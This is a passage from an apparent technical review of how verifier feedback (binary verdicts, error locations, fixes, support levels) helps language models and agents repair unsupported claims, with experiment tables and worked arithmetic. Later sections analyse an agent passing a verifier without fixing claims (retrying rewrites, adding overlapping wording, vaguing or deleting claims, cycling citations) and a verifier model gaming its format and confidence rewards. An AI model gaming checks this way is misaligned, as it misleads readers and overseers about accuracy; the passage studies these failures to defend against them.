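The error's location alone provided most of the benefit as measured by AlignScore. It provided half the benefit on TofuEval and about a fifth on UltraChat as measured by GPT-4's ratings. Adding the reason and the fix clearly helped this 8-billion-parameter model, but the critiques always contained both, so we can't tell from this experiment which of them mattered.

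A poor critique can make a text worse. When Llama 2 revised UltraChat texts using critiques from another copy of itself, both without fine-tuning, GPT-4 scored 32% of the revisions below the original and 2% above it. With critiques from the fine-tuned version, these shares were 8% and 11%. On TofuEval, however, the fine-tuned critic raised the share of revisions scored below the original from 10% to 17%, and also raised the share scored above it, so the reviser was evidently weak too.

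Another experiment on summaries suggests that a more accurate verifier can help more than a critique. In *ReFeed*, Yun, Oh and colleagues (2025) tested several revision methods with Llama 3.1 8B. In the simplest, the reviser was told which sentences a verifier had labelled unfaithful, then generated its own reasons for the labels and revised the summary. GPT-4o scored faithfulness (the absence of factual errors) and completeness (the share of key facts that the summary covers).

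| Method | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 78.0 | 46.4 |
| Flagged sentences from an 8B verifier | 80.7 | 45.9 |
| Wadhwa and colleagues' method, with an 8B verifier | 81.2 | 42.8 |
| Flagged sentences from a 70B verifier | 82.2 | 47.1 |

Adding the critique step raised faithfulness by 0.5 points, whereas replacing the verifier with a larger one raised it by 1.5. The method with critiques also lost more key facts than the one without. The two methods use different prompts, so these differences aren't due only to the critique. Still, a list of binary sentence verdicts was enough to produce most of the improvement in faithfulness, probably because the reviser could compare each listed sentence with the document.

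Yun and colleagues also show why a revision experiment should measure what information a text loses. Deleting every doubtful sentence would improve faithfulness but also remove supported information. Wadhwa and colleagues asked for minimal edits and counted the words changed, but none of their four main measures penalises a reviser for deleting something useful.

### Three levels of feedback

Wadhwa et al. and Yun et al. both test whether a document supports the revised text. The next four experiments mostly use mathematics, code, logic and science questions, where the reviser usually has to work out the right answer, whereas a reviser of a summary can look it up in the source. These experiments only resemble claim verification, but they vary the feedback more directly.

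In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) began with answers from OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult prompts. A second model inserted one error at a time. Each error reversed a cause and its effect, left out a crucial detail, swapped a name or number, or inverted a logical condition. For each error, the second model also wrote three short comments in the style of a user. For a reversed cause, one comment gives the fix ("Other way around, X causes Y"), one describes the problem ("I think you mixed up cause and effect"), and one just rejects the answer ("Nope").

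Two models revised the faulty answers, and a third, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision had corrected the inserted error.

| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Only that the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

For both models, saying only "wrong" gave about a third of the benefit of supplying the fix. Describing the problem added 6 points for Qwen, the weaker model, and about 3 for Gemini. Supplying the fix added another 15 points for Qwen and about 3 for Gemini. Qwen therefore gained far more from the fix, and its largest gain came from no longer having to find the correction itself.

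The sizes of these steps are uncertain. The results without feedback and with the fix come from 500 prompts for each kind of error, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested the two weaker levels on only 100 for each. Their appendix also gives different figures for Gemini: 81.7% with no feedback, 84.9% with "wrong" and 90.9% with a description of the problem. There, describing the problem adds 6 points over "wrong" alone, rather than 3. For reversed causes, "wrong" lowered the success rate from 84.8% to 79.6%, but with about 100 answers, a drop of this size could be chance. The order of the levels is the same in both sets of figures.

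The experiment probably overestimates how much including the fix helps. The judge decided whether a revision was correct by comparing it with the comment that contains the fix, which revisers at the top level had read. Also, all the comments were about real errors, whereas a verifier sometimes flags supported claims and would then suggest a wrong fix.

The experiment also gives a reason to distrust general ratings of revised text. Don-Yehiya and colleagues picked out 205 cases in which Gemini 3 Flash corrected the error only with feedback. When the judge compared the revisions made with and without feedback for overall quality, it preferred the corrected one in only 54.6% of these cases. The revisions without feedback often had better style or formatting. Wadhwa and colleagues instructed their GPT-4 judge to look for factual inconsistencies, which should reduce this problem, but its win rates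 may still not reflect small corrections.

### The value of knowing that an answer is wrong

In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) tested the smallest useful signal by telling models only whether their first answer was right. Five models answered 709 four-option multiple-choice questions about mathematical reasoning and could change each answer after receiving this signal. Their accuracy was 1.1 to 7.4 points higher than when they reconsidered without any signal.

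Part of this gain came from leaving right answers alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 80.7% when it reconsidered its answers without a signal, and rose to 87.2% with one. All five models kept an answer at least 97% of the time when told it was right. A verdict of "supported" can therefore also help a reviser, by preventing unnecessary changes to good sentences.

Learning that an answer was wrong helped only some models correct it more often than chance. With one option ruled out, random guessing among the other three would be right 33.3% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41.3% of its wrong answers, Claude 37.2%, GPT-4o 33.4%, and Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B about 17%. Tao and colleagues didn't test richer feedback, so the experiment can't show whether a reason would have helped the weaker models. A reviser with a source document has an advantage over these models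 because it can reread the document after a negative verdict.

In *RCoT*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared telling a model only that its solution to a mathematics problem was wrong with telling it why. Their method, also called RCoT, has the model reconstruct the problem from its solution. If the reconstruction omits or adds a condition, the solution probably did too, and the feedback includes the discrepancy. In a separate test, the researchers read the solutions and wrote the feedback themselves.

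The table gives ChatGPT's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its accuracy before any feedback was 79.0%.

| Source of the feedback | "Your answer is wrong" and a request to double-check | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| RCoT | 80.0% | 82.0% |
| People | 86.3% | 94.6% |

Removing the reasons from the human feedback lowered accuracy by 8.3 points, but removing them from RCoT's feedback lowered it by only 2. RCoT often failed to identify the reason for an error. Among 100 wrong answers that Xue and colleagues examined, it found the cause of 26. It found none of the 55 mistakes that weren't misreadings of the problem, such as calculation errors.

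In the table's first column, the same bare message raised accuracy by 1 point when RCoT decided which solutions were wrong and by 7.3 points when people did. Accurate binary verdicts therefore helped nearly as much as the reasons people wrote. On AQuA, a harder set of problems, telling ChatGPT to double-check every answer even lowered its accuracy, from 51.3% to 42.7%.

### Editing the text directly

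Feedback usually arrives as a new message after the faulty answer, so the model still reads the error before it writes again. In *In-Place Feedback*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead had an editor change the faulty words in the answer itself and delete any later text that depended on them, and the model continued from there. In the automated tests, GPT-5-mini wrote the feedback, with access to the correct final answer but instructions not to reveal it, and also did the editing.

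Choi and colleagues ran the experiment with two kinds of feedback, one that located the error and suggested a fix, and one that only located the error. The next table gives accuracy on MATH-hard (difficult mathematics problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions) after nine rounds.

| Model and data | Start | Location, by message | Location, in place | Location and fix, by message | Location and fix, in place |
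|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, MATH-hard | 49.2% | 67.0% | 72.2% | 82.8% | 87.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B, GPQA | 5.6% | 11.1% | 15.1% | 27.0% | 53.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GPQA | 10.3% | 15.9% | 23.0% | 46.0% | 69.1% |

When feedback was given by message, location alone produced about half of the improvement that location and fix produced together on MATH-hard, and a quarter or less on GPQA. The fix probably mattered more on GPQA because it supplied scientific knowledge that the small models lacked. In claim verification, the source usually contains the information needed for a repair, or else the repair is to delete something, so the fix should matter less as long as the reviser can find the relevant passage.

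In-place editing locates the error precisely and also removes it from the text that the model reads. To separate these effects, Choi and colleagues tested another version in which the model received the edited answer in a new message, with the original error still in the conversation above it.

On GPQA, this version raised Gemma's final accuracy from 27.0% with ordinary messages to 51.6%, and Qwen's from 46.0% to 61.1%. Removing the old conversation added another 2 points for Gemma and 8 for Qwen. On MATH-hard, applying the edit changed accuracy by less than 2 points for either model, while removing the old conversation added 3 points for Gemma and 7 for Qwen. Both changes therefore have an effect, but their relative size depends on the task. The version that Choi and colleagues call "localized" also includes a correction that the editor has already made, so location alone doesn't explain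 its advantage.

These gains came even though GPT-5-mini edited poorly. In a check of its edits to Gemma's MATH-hard answers, only 40.6% were fully appropriate. The researchers also asked 15 people to revise summaries of scientific papers they knew well, and the participants rated in-place editing above messages on all five questions. This test involved sources, but the questions covered things such as satisfaction and fatigue, not whether the paper supported the final summary.

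A sensible way for a system to repair its own claims is to remove a flagged sentence from the draft before prompting for a replacement. This requires the location of the error, but not a grade, a reason or a suggested fix.

### A support level as feedback

In these experiments, revisers learn that a text is wrong, where it is wrong, why, or how to fix it. None receives only a support level, such as full, partial or no support. The benefits of location, reasons and fixes are therefore evidence for structured diagnoses, but they don't show that a graded scale helps. Even a strictly binary verifier can locate errors if it judges each sentence or atomic claim separately.

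The closest evidence comes from *LLMRefine*, a 2024 paper by Wenda Xu and colleagues. Yun and colleagues cite it for the finding that binary feedback improved revisions more than a numerical score did, and that adding a critique helped further. This is only indirect, weak evidence against graded verdicts, because a quality score doesn't measure how well a source supports a claim and, according to Wadhwa and colleagues, *LLMRefine* aimed to improve overall quality, not factual accuracy.

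A "partial" label would indicate that the reviser should keep some of the sentence, but a reviser with the source and instructions to make minimal edits can often determine this without the label. The label would also have to be accurate to help, and in the TREC study, human judges who graded from scratch agreed with only a third of GPT-4o's "partial" labels.

The verifier's confidence could be more useful to a reviser than the support level. Nearly half of the sentences that MiniCheck flagged in TofuEval were false alarms, yet the critique prompt was written as if each flagged sentence contained an error. In a sample of 50 critiques per model, GPT-4 suggested no change in 20%, while the fine-tuned Llama 3 and Llama 2 critics did so in 2% and 4%. A reviser told that a flag had an even chance of being wrong could check the source again before editing, but these experiments don't test that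 either.

A direct test would give revisers the same flagged sentences with either "not supported", a support level, a confidence score or the faulty words. It would include sentences the verifier flagged wrongly, and people would judge how well supported the revised sentences are and how much information was lost. It would also need more data than the TofuEval experiment, in which MiniCheck flagged only about 130 summaries. Suppose that adding a support level raises the share of good revisions by 3 percentage points, and that for 10% of sentences, only one of the two revisions, with or without the level, is good. Researchers would then need nearly 900 flagged sentences for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the 5% significance level.

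## Verifiers inside agents that correct their own work

A reviser with one flagged sentence and one document can only rewrite the sentence. An agent that writes a research report can also search again, cite a different page, weaken the claim, delete it or stop. A detailed verdict should be more useful to the agent than to the reviser, because the best action depends on why the claim failed. But the agent also has more ways to pass the verifier's checks without improving the report.

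### Matching the action to the problem

If an agent writes "60% of participants significantly improved" and cites a study, the verdict "not supported" is consistent with at least five different problems, and the verdict itself may be wrong.

| Problem | Best action | What the agent needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| The study gives the figure as 20% | Edit the figure | The conflicting passage |
| The study reports no statistical test | Search for one, and delete "significantly" if the search fails | Which detail lacks evidence |
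| The agent read the result on one page and cited another | Change the citation | Which retrieved page supports the claim |
| The study only quotes an investigator who thought the improvement significant | Weaken the claim or attribute it | How the source words it |
| Several searches have found no evidence | Delete the claim or stop | What the agent has already searched |
| The verifier may have misread the study | Check again before any edit | The verifier's confidence |

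A support level wouldn't distinguish these cases, since "partial" fits both the wrong figure and the missing test. To suggest a better citation, the verifier has to read everything the agent retrieved, not just the cited page.

The critique prompt that Wadhwa and colleagues wrote for GPT-4 lists seven kinds of error, and several of them suggest a specific repair. If a summary states an opinion as fact, the reviser can attribute the opinion. If it uses "will" where the document uses "may", the reviser can choose a weaker verb. If it includes information from outside the document, the reviser can add a source or delete the information. But the template that turned GPT-4's output into training feedback left out the kind of error, so the experiment doesn't show whether including it helps a reviser.

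In *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose the same principle for problem-solving systems in general, that a correction should target the kind of error that occurred. They point out that drawing more samples from a model can average out random errors but not an error that all the samples share. Similarly, if a page lacks a fact, rewriting the claim from that page, however many times, won't make it supported. They offer the principle as a hypothesis, so it still needs experiments.

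*SAGE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) introduces an agent that answers questions about pages of ancient Chinese books and chooses its next step partly from claim verdicts. Its verifier splits a draft answer into atomic claims and labels each one supported, contradicted or insufficiently supported. Fixed rules then determine whether the agent stops, looks for more evidence or abstains. There is no separate rule for editing a contradicted claim.

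The verifier improved the answers only slightly. On questions that need historical knowledge, the full system scored 11.81 on a measure of overlap with a reference answer. It scored 11.23 without the verifier and 9.34 without the planner, and the same model answering directly scored 6.80. Overlap is a poor measure of whether sources support an answer, so these scores may miss some of the verifier's benefit.

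The share of supported claims rose from 69.2% to 74.5% when the verifier sent the agent back for more evidence. The same verifier produced both figures, and it had chosen these answers because it rated them poorly. If its ratings contain random error, they would tend to rise on a second try even if the answers were no better.

### What false alarms cost

Wadhwa and colleagues measured a precision of 0.54 and a recall of 0.64 for MiniCheck's flags on TofuEval sentences. At those rates, if 20 sentences in a 100-sentence report were faulty, MiniCheck would catch about 13 of them (0.64 × 20). It would flag about 24 sentences in total (13 / 0.54), so about 11 of the flagged sentences would be fine.

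If the agent deletes all 24 flagged sentences, it loses the 11 good ones among them. It could instead send the 24 to a second verifier first. If that verifier rejects 80% of faulty sentences and 20% of good ones, and its errors are independent of MiniCheck's, it confirms about 10 of the 13 correct flags and 2 of the 11 false alarms.

| Policy | Good sentences lost | Faulty sentences left | Faulty share of the final report |
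|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0 | 20 | 20% |
| Delete every flagged sentence | 11 | 7 | 9% |
| Delete only if the second verifier agrees | 2 | 10 | 11% |

The second check saves 9 good sentences but lets 3 faulty ones back in, so it is worthwhile only if leaving a faulty sentence is less than three times as bad as losing a good one. With the penalties from the earlier example (10 for keeping an unsupported claim and 2 for deleting a supported one), adding the second check before deletion raises the total penalty from 92 to 104.

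The second check is more useful if the agent uses it to choose between deletion and revision. The agent could delete the 12 sentences that both verifiers reject and revise the 12 on which they disagree. The total penalty would then be 86: 2 × 2 for the lost sentences, 12 for the revisions and 70 for the faulty sentences that MiniCheck missed. This is a small improvement on 92, and the work of running 24 extra checks could outweigh it.

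Most of the penalty comes from the 7 missed sentences, which a second check of only the flagged sentences can't catch. If the second verifier checked the 76 accepted sentences instead, and the agent deleted every sentence that either verifier rejected, the penalty would fall to about 64. But the report would lose about 25 of its 80 good sentences, which few writers would accept. An agent that can revise or recheck a sentence therefore has an advantage over one that can only delete it.

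These calculations assume that the second verifier makes different mistakes. Running MiniCheck again would confirm all 24 flags, and another verifier that relies on shared wording would repeat many of its errors.

Precision also depends on how common errors are. MiniCheck's balanced accuracy on these sentences is 73.6% and its recall is 64%, so it flags about 17% of good sentences. At that rate, the report with 20 faulty sentences would have 13 false alarms, not 11, because errors are slightly more common in TofuEval. If a better writing model made 5 errors in 100 sentences, MiniCheck would catch 3 of them and wrongly flag 16 other sentences, so about five in six of its flags would be wrong.

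False alarms do more harm when the reviser follows nearly all the feedback it receives. Wadhwa and colleagues read 50 revisions from each of three models and checked how much of the feedback each revision carried out. The average was 92% for GPT-4, 96% for the fine-tuned Llama 3 and 69% for the fine-tuned Llama 2. High compliance helps when the feedback is right, but it also means the reviser will follow most of the wrong instructions. The reviser therefore needs explicit permission to leave a flagged sentence alone.

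### Two early systems

In 2023, Akari Asai and colleagues introduced Self-RAG, which trains a language model to grade the support for its text as it writes. The model produces special markers along with the text, and one of them grades whether a retrieved passage gives full, partial or no support to the segment just written. The system drafts several continuations from different passages and ranks them partly by a support score, which is the probability of full support plus half the probability of partial support.

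That score mixes degree of support with confidence. A segment that is certainly half supported gets 0.5, and so does one that is equally likely to be fully supported or unsupported. This does little harm in Self-RAG, which only has to choose the best of several drafts. An agent repairing the chosen draft would need to distinguish the two cases.

In CRITIC, from Zhibin Gou and colleagues in the same year, a language model drafts an answer, runs a search or a program to test it, writes a critique based on the result, and rewrites the answer. When Gou and colleagues removed the tools, so that the model criticised its answers from memory, the gains mostly vanished and accuracy sometimes fell, which suggests that the improvement came more from the tools' new information than from writing a critique.

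### Binary and detailed feedback over several attempts

In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models up to five attempts at a task, with feedback after each failure. In one test, five models each worked on 30 tasks that call for specialist knowledge and have many separate requirements. Of the requirements missed in the first attempt, the table gives the share that the best later attempt met.

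| What the model received | Missed requirements repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing, not even its earlier answers | 36.5% |
| Its earlier answers and the verdict that they had failed | 34.4% |
| A critique by a model that didn't know the grading criteria | 36.8% |
| A critique by a model that knew the criteria | 73.8% |

Revising from a bare verdict worked no better than starting over, and neither did revising from a detailed critique by a model that didn't know the criteria. Detail helped only when it gave the reviser new information.

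On programming tasks, however, a bare verdict was enough to help a strong model. The share of tasks Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved was 17 to 26 percentage points higher with it than in five independent attempts, because the model could often work out why its code had failed. For DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash, the difference was at most 3.3 points.

Claim repair is like programming if the agent has the source and can find the error by rereading it. It is more like the specialist tasks if the verifier applies a standard the agent doesn't know, such as rejecting every sentence with one unsupported qualifier. A developer should therefore state the verifier's standard in the agent's instructions, which takes almost no work and may make some of the detailed feedback unnecessary.

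Separate binary verdicts can also work well. On AdvancedIF, a test of following complex instructions, Yen and colleagues gave each model a verdict on every requirement. The nearest equivalent for a report is a binary verdict on each atomic claim. With this feedback, seven models solved between 93% and 100% of 30 tasks within five attempts, compared with 50% to 83% in five independent attempts. But the same grader gave the feedback and scored the attempts, so under the experiment's definition of success the models never faced a false alarm, whereas an agent using MiniCheck would face many.

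Even accurate feedback doesn't ensure a good revision. Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 classify 842 revisions, and it rated 44% as addressing all of the feedback, 34% some of it and 22% none. A second model put 80% of a sample into the same categories, so the shares are approximate. Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted identical code in 48% of its revisions.

In one example, the assistant was a strength-training coach for women, and a user from a men's netball team asked for a plan. The criteria required a refusal that explicitly cited the user's gender as the reason. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused in all five attempts but kept citing the netball team instead, even though the verifier's feedback was correct and specific.

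Some revisions addressed all the feedback but still failed because they broke a requirement the previous attempt had met. The same could happen in a report if an agent corrects a figure but leaves a later sentence that depends on the old one. The verifier should therefore recheck the surrounding text after each edit.

The agent also needs a good record of its earlier attempts. When Yen and colleagues replaced the full attempts in the prompt with a summary, success fell by 14.4 points on a medical benchmark, 7.2 on research reports and 6.1 on the specialist tasks. It hardly changed on the other three benchmarks.

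### Feedback that repeats the agent's mistake

If a verifier reads the agent's draft while interpreting the source, an error in the draft can influence the verifier's interpretation. *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem mainly with image descriptions, where the question is whether a picture, rather than a document, supports each claim.

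They compared four versions of a system based on one 7-billion-parameter model. The simplest only writes a caption. In the "naive" version, the model receives the image and its own caption together, writes feedback and revises the caption. In the other two, the model lists the facts in the image without access to the caption, and separately lists the claims in the caption. One gives feedback as ordinary text, while the other, TIGER, scores each claim and repairs those with the highest scores.

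| Version | Captions that mention an absent object | Similarity to reference captions |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 7.0% | 0.588 |
| Naive feedback | 8.0% | 0.528 |
| Separate lists, feedback as text | about 7% | 0.603 |
| Separate lists, ranked claims (TIGER) | 5.0% | 0.643 |

This evidence does not fully support the paper's title. Naive feedback raised the share of captions that mention an object absent from the image by only one percentage point, and results varied by about 0.8 points between runs. The fall in similarity to the reference captions is much clearer. Volcano, an existing method that also writes feedback from the image and caption together, left the share at 7.0%. Naive feedback can therefore make text worse, but it does not necessarily increase unsupported claims.

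A further test supports the proposed mechanism. Zhao and colleagues chose 1,000 images of familiar scenes, such as a beach, that each lacked an object often found there. Naive feedback mentioned the absent object in 5.0% of cases, compared with 2.0% for TIGER's feedback.

TIGER's score for a claim is (1 − *s*) + λ*c*, where *s* is how well the listed facts support the claim, *c* is how strongly they conflict with it, and λ is the weight given to conflict. Ranking claims by this score gave better results than feedback in words, which is some of the most direct evidence that a graded score can help inside a correction loop. However, the ranked version also limits how many claims the model revises, which may explain part of the improvement.

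The score also doesn't separate missing support from direct conflict, a distinction a research agent would need. Both raise the score and lead to the same kind of repair. An agent that received *s* and *c* separately could search when support is low and edit when conflict is high. TIGER also repairs a fixed share of the claims in each round, so it may rewrite correct claims once the errors are gone.

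### Verifiers that accept too much

A verifier that approves bad work gives the agent no reason to correct it. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, found this problem in agents that use websites and desktop programs. In a typical case, an agent has to buy the cheapest version of a certain product. It searches for the product's name and puts the first result in the cart without comparing prices, and the verifier accepts this with a made-up justification.

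Andrade and colleagues reduced the problem by splitting the check into two steps. The verifier first describes how someone would normally carry out the task, without seeing what the agent did, and then compares the agent's actions with that description. Doing both steps in a single response worked less well. The two-step approach resembles TIGER's separate lists.

The table shows results on VisualWebArena, a set of 910 web tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as both agent and verifier. In the last column, the agent received written feedback whenever the verifier rejected its work.

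| Verifier | Failed attempts caught | Successful attempts accepted | Tasks the agent completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 45% |
| One step | 47% | 90% | 46% |
| Two steps | 71% | 84% | 54% |

The one-step verifier was nearly useless in the loop because it missed half of the failures. The two-step verifier helped far more, even though it rejected more successful attempts. A developer who measured only how many successful attempts were accepted would still have thought the one-step verifier was good.

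The verifier wrongly rejected successful work in 7.4% of all tasks, but the agent still succeeded in most of these (6.6% of all tasks) and failed in only 0.8%. In one case, the agent looked up the item again and gave the same correct answer, then after another rejection opened the item's page and gave the answer a third time. If an agent handled wrongly flagged sentences as well, only about one of MiniCheck's 11 false alarms would lead to a worse sentence. The agent would have to recheck its evidence and be able to keep its original claim.

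False alarms can still use up the agent's steps. In another task, the user would have accepted an item from either Ohio or Pennsylvania, but the verifier required the cheapest across both states. The agent had already found a valid answer, but it ran out of steps while comparing the two states. Correct feedback can also fail, as when the verifier told an agent to calculate shipping costs before leaving a review and the agent then made a series of poor moves and never recovered.

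The verifier's accuracy also mattered when the agent received only a verdict. In a separate test, the agent received a verdict on its attempt, wrote notes on what to change, and started again. After three rounds, the success rate had risen by up to 21 points with verdicts from the benchmark's own scripts, by up to 10.4 points with verdicts from the two-step verifier, and by very little with verdicts from the one-step verifier.

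This study also suggests a reason to use a middle label. The one-step verifier chose between success, partial success and failure, and the researchers counted partial success as failure. With only success and failure to choose from, it caught 36% of failed attempts instead of 47%, while both versions accepted 90% of successful ones. On the desktop tasks, the difference was only 63% against 61%. A lenient model may use the middle label for doubtful cases that it would otherwise approve. A developer could therefore use three labels inside the verifier and still send the agent a strict yes or no.

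### Passing the check without fixing the claim

Cai and colleagues warn that systems can exploit or overfit the components that validate their work. An agent can do this unintentionally by trying repeatedly until the verifier accepts something.

Suppose an agent rewrites a faulty sentence until MiniCheck accepts it, and each rewrite has a 60% chance of fixing the error. MiniCheck accepts about 83% of good sentences and 36% of faulty ones. The probability that a rewrite is fixed and accepted is 0.6 × 0.83, or 0.50, and the probability that it is faulty and accepted is 0.4 × 0.36, or 0.14. Of the sentences MiniCheck accepts, 0.14 / 0.64, or 22%, are therefore still faulty. If each rewrite has only a 20% chance of fixing the error, this share rises to 63%. Allowing more attempts can't lower it, because the loop ends as soon as MiniCheck accepts a faulty sentence.

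In the running example, the source reads "60% of subjects showed improvement", and the agent could change its claim to "60% of subjects showed significant improvement". The error remains, but the share of the claim's adjacent word pairs that also occur in the source rises from one in four to three in five. Godbole and Jia found that verifiers catch only about half of the unsupported claims with the most overlap, so the rewritten claim is more likely to pass.

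An agent can also satisfy even a perfect verifier by making a claim vaguer or deleting it. "Some participants improved" is fully supported, but the reader no longer learns how many. Deleting the sentence removes the useful figure along with the error. Both edits can be right when the evidence is weak, but they are a problem when the agent uses them to avoid a search. An empty report would score well if support were the only measure.

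An agent that can change citations may also try one page after another until the verifier accepts one. If the verifier wrongly accepts an irrelevant page 5% of the time, and its errors are independent, an agent that tries ten irrelevant pages has a 40% chance of getting an unsupported claim accepted. The agent may also find an unreliable page that supports the claim. The verifier would be right to accept this page, because it checks whether the page supports the claim, not whether the claim is true.

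A rising pass rate is therefore weak evidence that a correction loop works, as Llama 2's revisions of the UltraChat texts suggested. Training a model against a verifier carries a similar risk, because it rewards whatever passes.

Developers can make these failures less likely. A different verifier, whose feedback the agent never receives, can make the final check, so that an edit that exploits the first verifier's weaknesses still has to pass the second. The system can also list the atomic claims in the original text and record which ones the agent kept, weakened or deleted. Limiting rewrites and replacement pages gives a claim fewer chances to pass by luck. When the agent reaches that limit, it should report the claim as unresolved.

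### What a report to the agent should contain

A useful verifier report would cover each claim separately and omit any field the verifier often gets wrong, because an agent that follows the report will act on the errors. The experiments support some fields much better than others.

| Field | What it helps the agent do | Experimental backing |
|---|---|---|
| Binary verdict on each claim | Choose what to work on and leave the rest alone | Good. Accurate verdicts helped in Andrade and colleagues' loops, and separate verdicts in Yen and colleagues' |
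| Faulty words | Make a small edit | Good, mostly from experiments with a single revision |
| Reason and suggested fix | Make a correction it couldn't work out itself | Good for weaker models and for criteria the agent doesn't know |
| Full record of earlier attempts | Avoid repeating a failed edit | Moderate. Summaries lowered success on three of Yen and colleagues' six benchmarks |
| Contradicted or missing | Choose between an edit and a search | Weak. Wu and colleagues use these labels but didn't test them separately |
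| Supporting or conflicting passage, including one from another page | Correct a detail or change the citation | Plausible, but these experiments don't isolate it |
| Confidence | Decide whether to check again | Theory and arithmetic only |
| Support level | Choose between repairing and deleting | None as feedback to the agent. A middle label made one verifier stricter |

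## Training with binary and with graded rewards

SEVA, the 3-billion-parameter verifier behind the running example about 60% of participants, outputs most of the fields that an agent could use. Yuan and colleagues trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a numerical reward for each output and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those with the highest rewards. They argue that a binary reward can't train a model to produce such detailed output, and that the reward has to grade each part. Their process reward worked better than their binary one, but their explanation doesn't fit their figures.

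### SEVA's output and training

For each claim and source, SEVA outputs four things:

- **Evidence alignment:** pairs of passages from the claim and the source, each marked as a match, a mismatch or not found.
- **Reasoning:** steps that each take one part of the claim, give the evidence for it, judge it supported, partly supported or not supported, and explain the judgment.
- **Label and confidence:** "attributable" or "not attributable", with a number from 0 to 1.
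- **Diagnosis:** for claims labelled "not attributable", a suggested fix and one of six error types, which are numerical exaggeration, negation flip, scope inflation, temporal shift, entity substitution and fabrication.

SEVA must choose exactly one error type, so it can't fully describe a claim with both a wrong date and a wrong name.

Yuan and colleagues first had GPT-4o-mini write outputs in this format for 4,992 examples from the entailment collection ANLI, and fine-tuned a small Qwen model on them. The fine-tuned model still produced invalid or incomplete outputs 28% of the time. They then trained it with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. The model generates eight outputs for each claim. Each output's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes outputs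 with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that claim.

The binary reward is 1 for a valid output with the right label and 0 for anything else. The process reward, which scores the parts of an output as well as its verdict, is

*R* = 0.10*F* + 0.30*A* + 0.30*C* + 0.15*L* + 0.15*D* + *K*.

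*F*, *A*, *C*, *L* and *D* are scores for format, evidence alignment, reasoning, label and diagnosis, respectively. *K* is +0.15*c* if the label is right and −0.10*c* if it is wrong, where *c* is the stated confidence.

| Verifier | Output | Macro F1 on ClearFacts |
|---|---|---|
| SEVA 3B before reinforcement learning | Structured | 64.9 |
| SEVA 3B, binary reward | Structured | below 65 |
| SEVA 3B, process reward | Structured | 69.0 |
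| GPT-4o-mini with SEVA's prompt | Structured | 69.8 |
| MiniCheck, Flan-T5 version (0.8B) | Label only | 68.3 |
| MiniCheck 7B | Label only | 81.2 |

The process reward's 4.1-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 6 points. Gains were larger on two other test sets, 8.6 points on FEVER (claims about Wikipedia) and 10.6 on TruthfulQA. But on ClearFacts, SEVA only matches a MiniCheck model a quarter of its size and trails the 7B MiniCheck by 12 points.

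Yuan and colleagues attribute that 12-point gap to training data, and say MiniCheck 7B was trained on 57,000 examples. Seo and colleagues give the number as 35,000, and 57,000 is the number of ANLI examples they used to train their own verifier, ClearCheck. MiniCheck 7B therefore had about seven times as many examples as SEVA, not the eleven times that 57,000 would imply, and it is also a larger model. Nobody has trained SEVA's base model on the same examples to output only a label, so it is unknown how much the longer output reduces accuracy.

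### Points for filled fields

After training with the process reward, SEVA's average score for "alignment quality" was 0.997 out of 1. The published scoring rules don't test whether a match between a claim and its evidence is right, so this score doesn't show that SEVA's matches are accurate.

| Component | Weight | What earns full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.10 | Valid output with all fields |
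| Evidence alignment | 0.30 | Each pair has text from the claim, text from the source or "not found", an allowed status, and passages of allowed length |
| Reasoning | 0.30 | Each step names a part of the claim, has at least 5 characters of evidence and 10 of explanation, and gives an allowed judgment |
| Label | 0.15 | The label is right |
| Diagnosis | 0.15 | For an unsupported claim, any of the six error types and a fix of at least 10 characters. For a supported claim, no error |

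In the running example, a verifier could pair "60% of participants" with "showed", mark the pair as a match, name the error as a temporal shift and suggest "Change the date". If the label were right and the reasoning steps had the required length, this nonsense would earn the same reward as the correct diagnosis.

A model can therefore earn 0.70 just by filling in fields. The alignment and format scores neared their maximum within the first 150 of 350 training steps, while F1 kept rising until the end. Yuan and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum, in which the model learns how to verify before it learns what to conclude. A simpler explanation is that filling in fields is easier than judging claims. They also saw the model game the format score in a trial without the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

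SEVA's diagnoses may still often be right, because it learned to write them from GPT-4o-mini's examples. But the reward doesn't favor a right diagnosis over a wrong one, and Yuan and colleagues don't measure how often SEVA names the right error. Their main argument for structured output is that it lets an agent correct its own text, but they don't test this, since no agent in their experiments revises anything using SEVA's output.

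### A confidence term that rewards certainty

Yuan and colleagues describe SEVA's confidence as calibrated, but the term *K* doesn't reward calibration. If the label has a probability *q* of being right, the expected value of *K* for a stated confidence *c* is

0.15*cq* − 0.10*c*(1 − *q*) = *c*(0.25*q* − 0.10).

This rises steadily with *c* whenever *q* is above 0.4. A verifier that picks the more likely of two labels always has a *q* of at least 0.5, so it earns the most by stating a confidence of 1. When *q* is 0.7, for example, an honest report of 0.7 earns about 0.05 on average, while a report of 1 earns 0.075.

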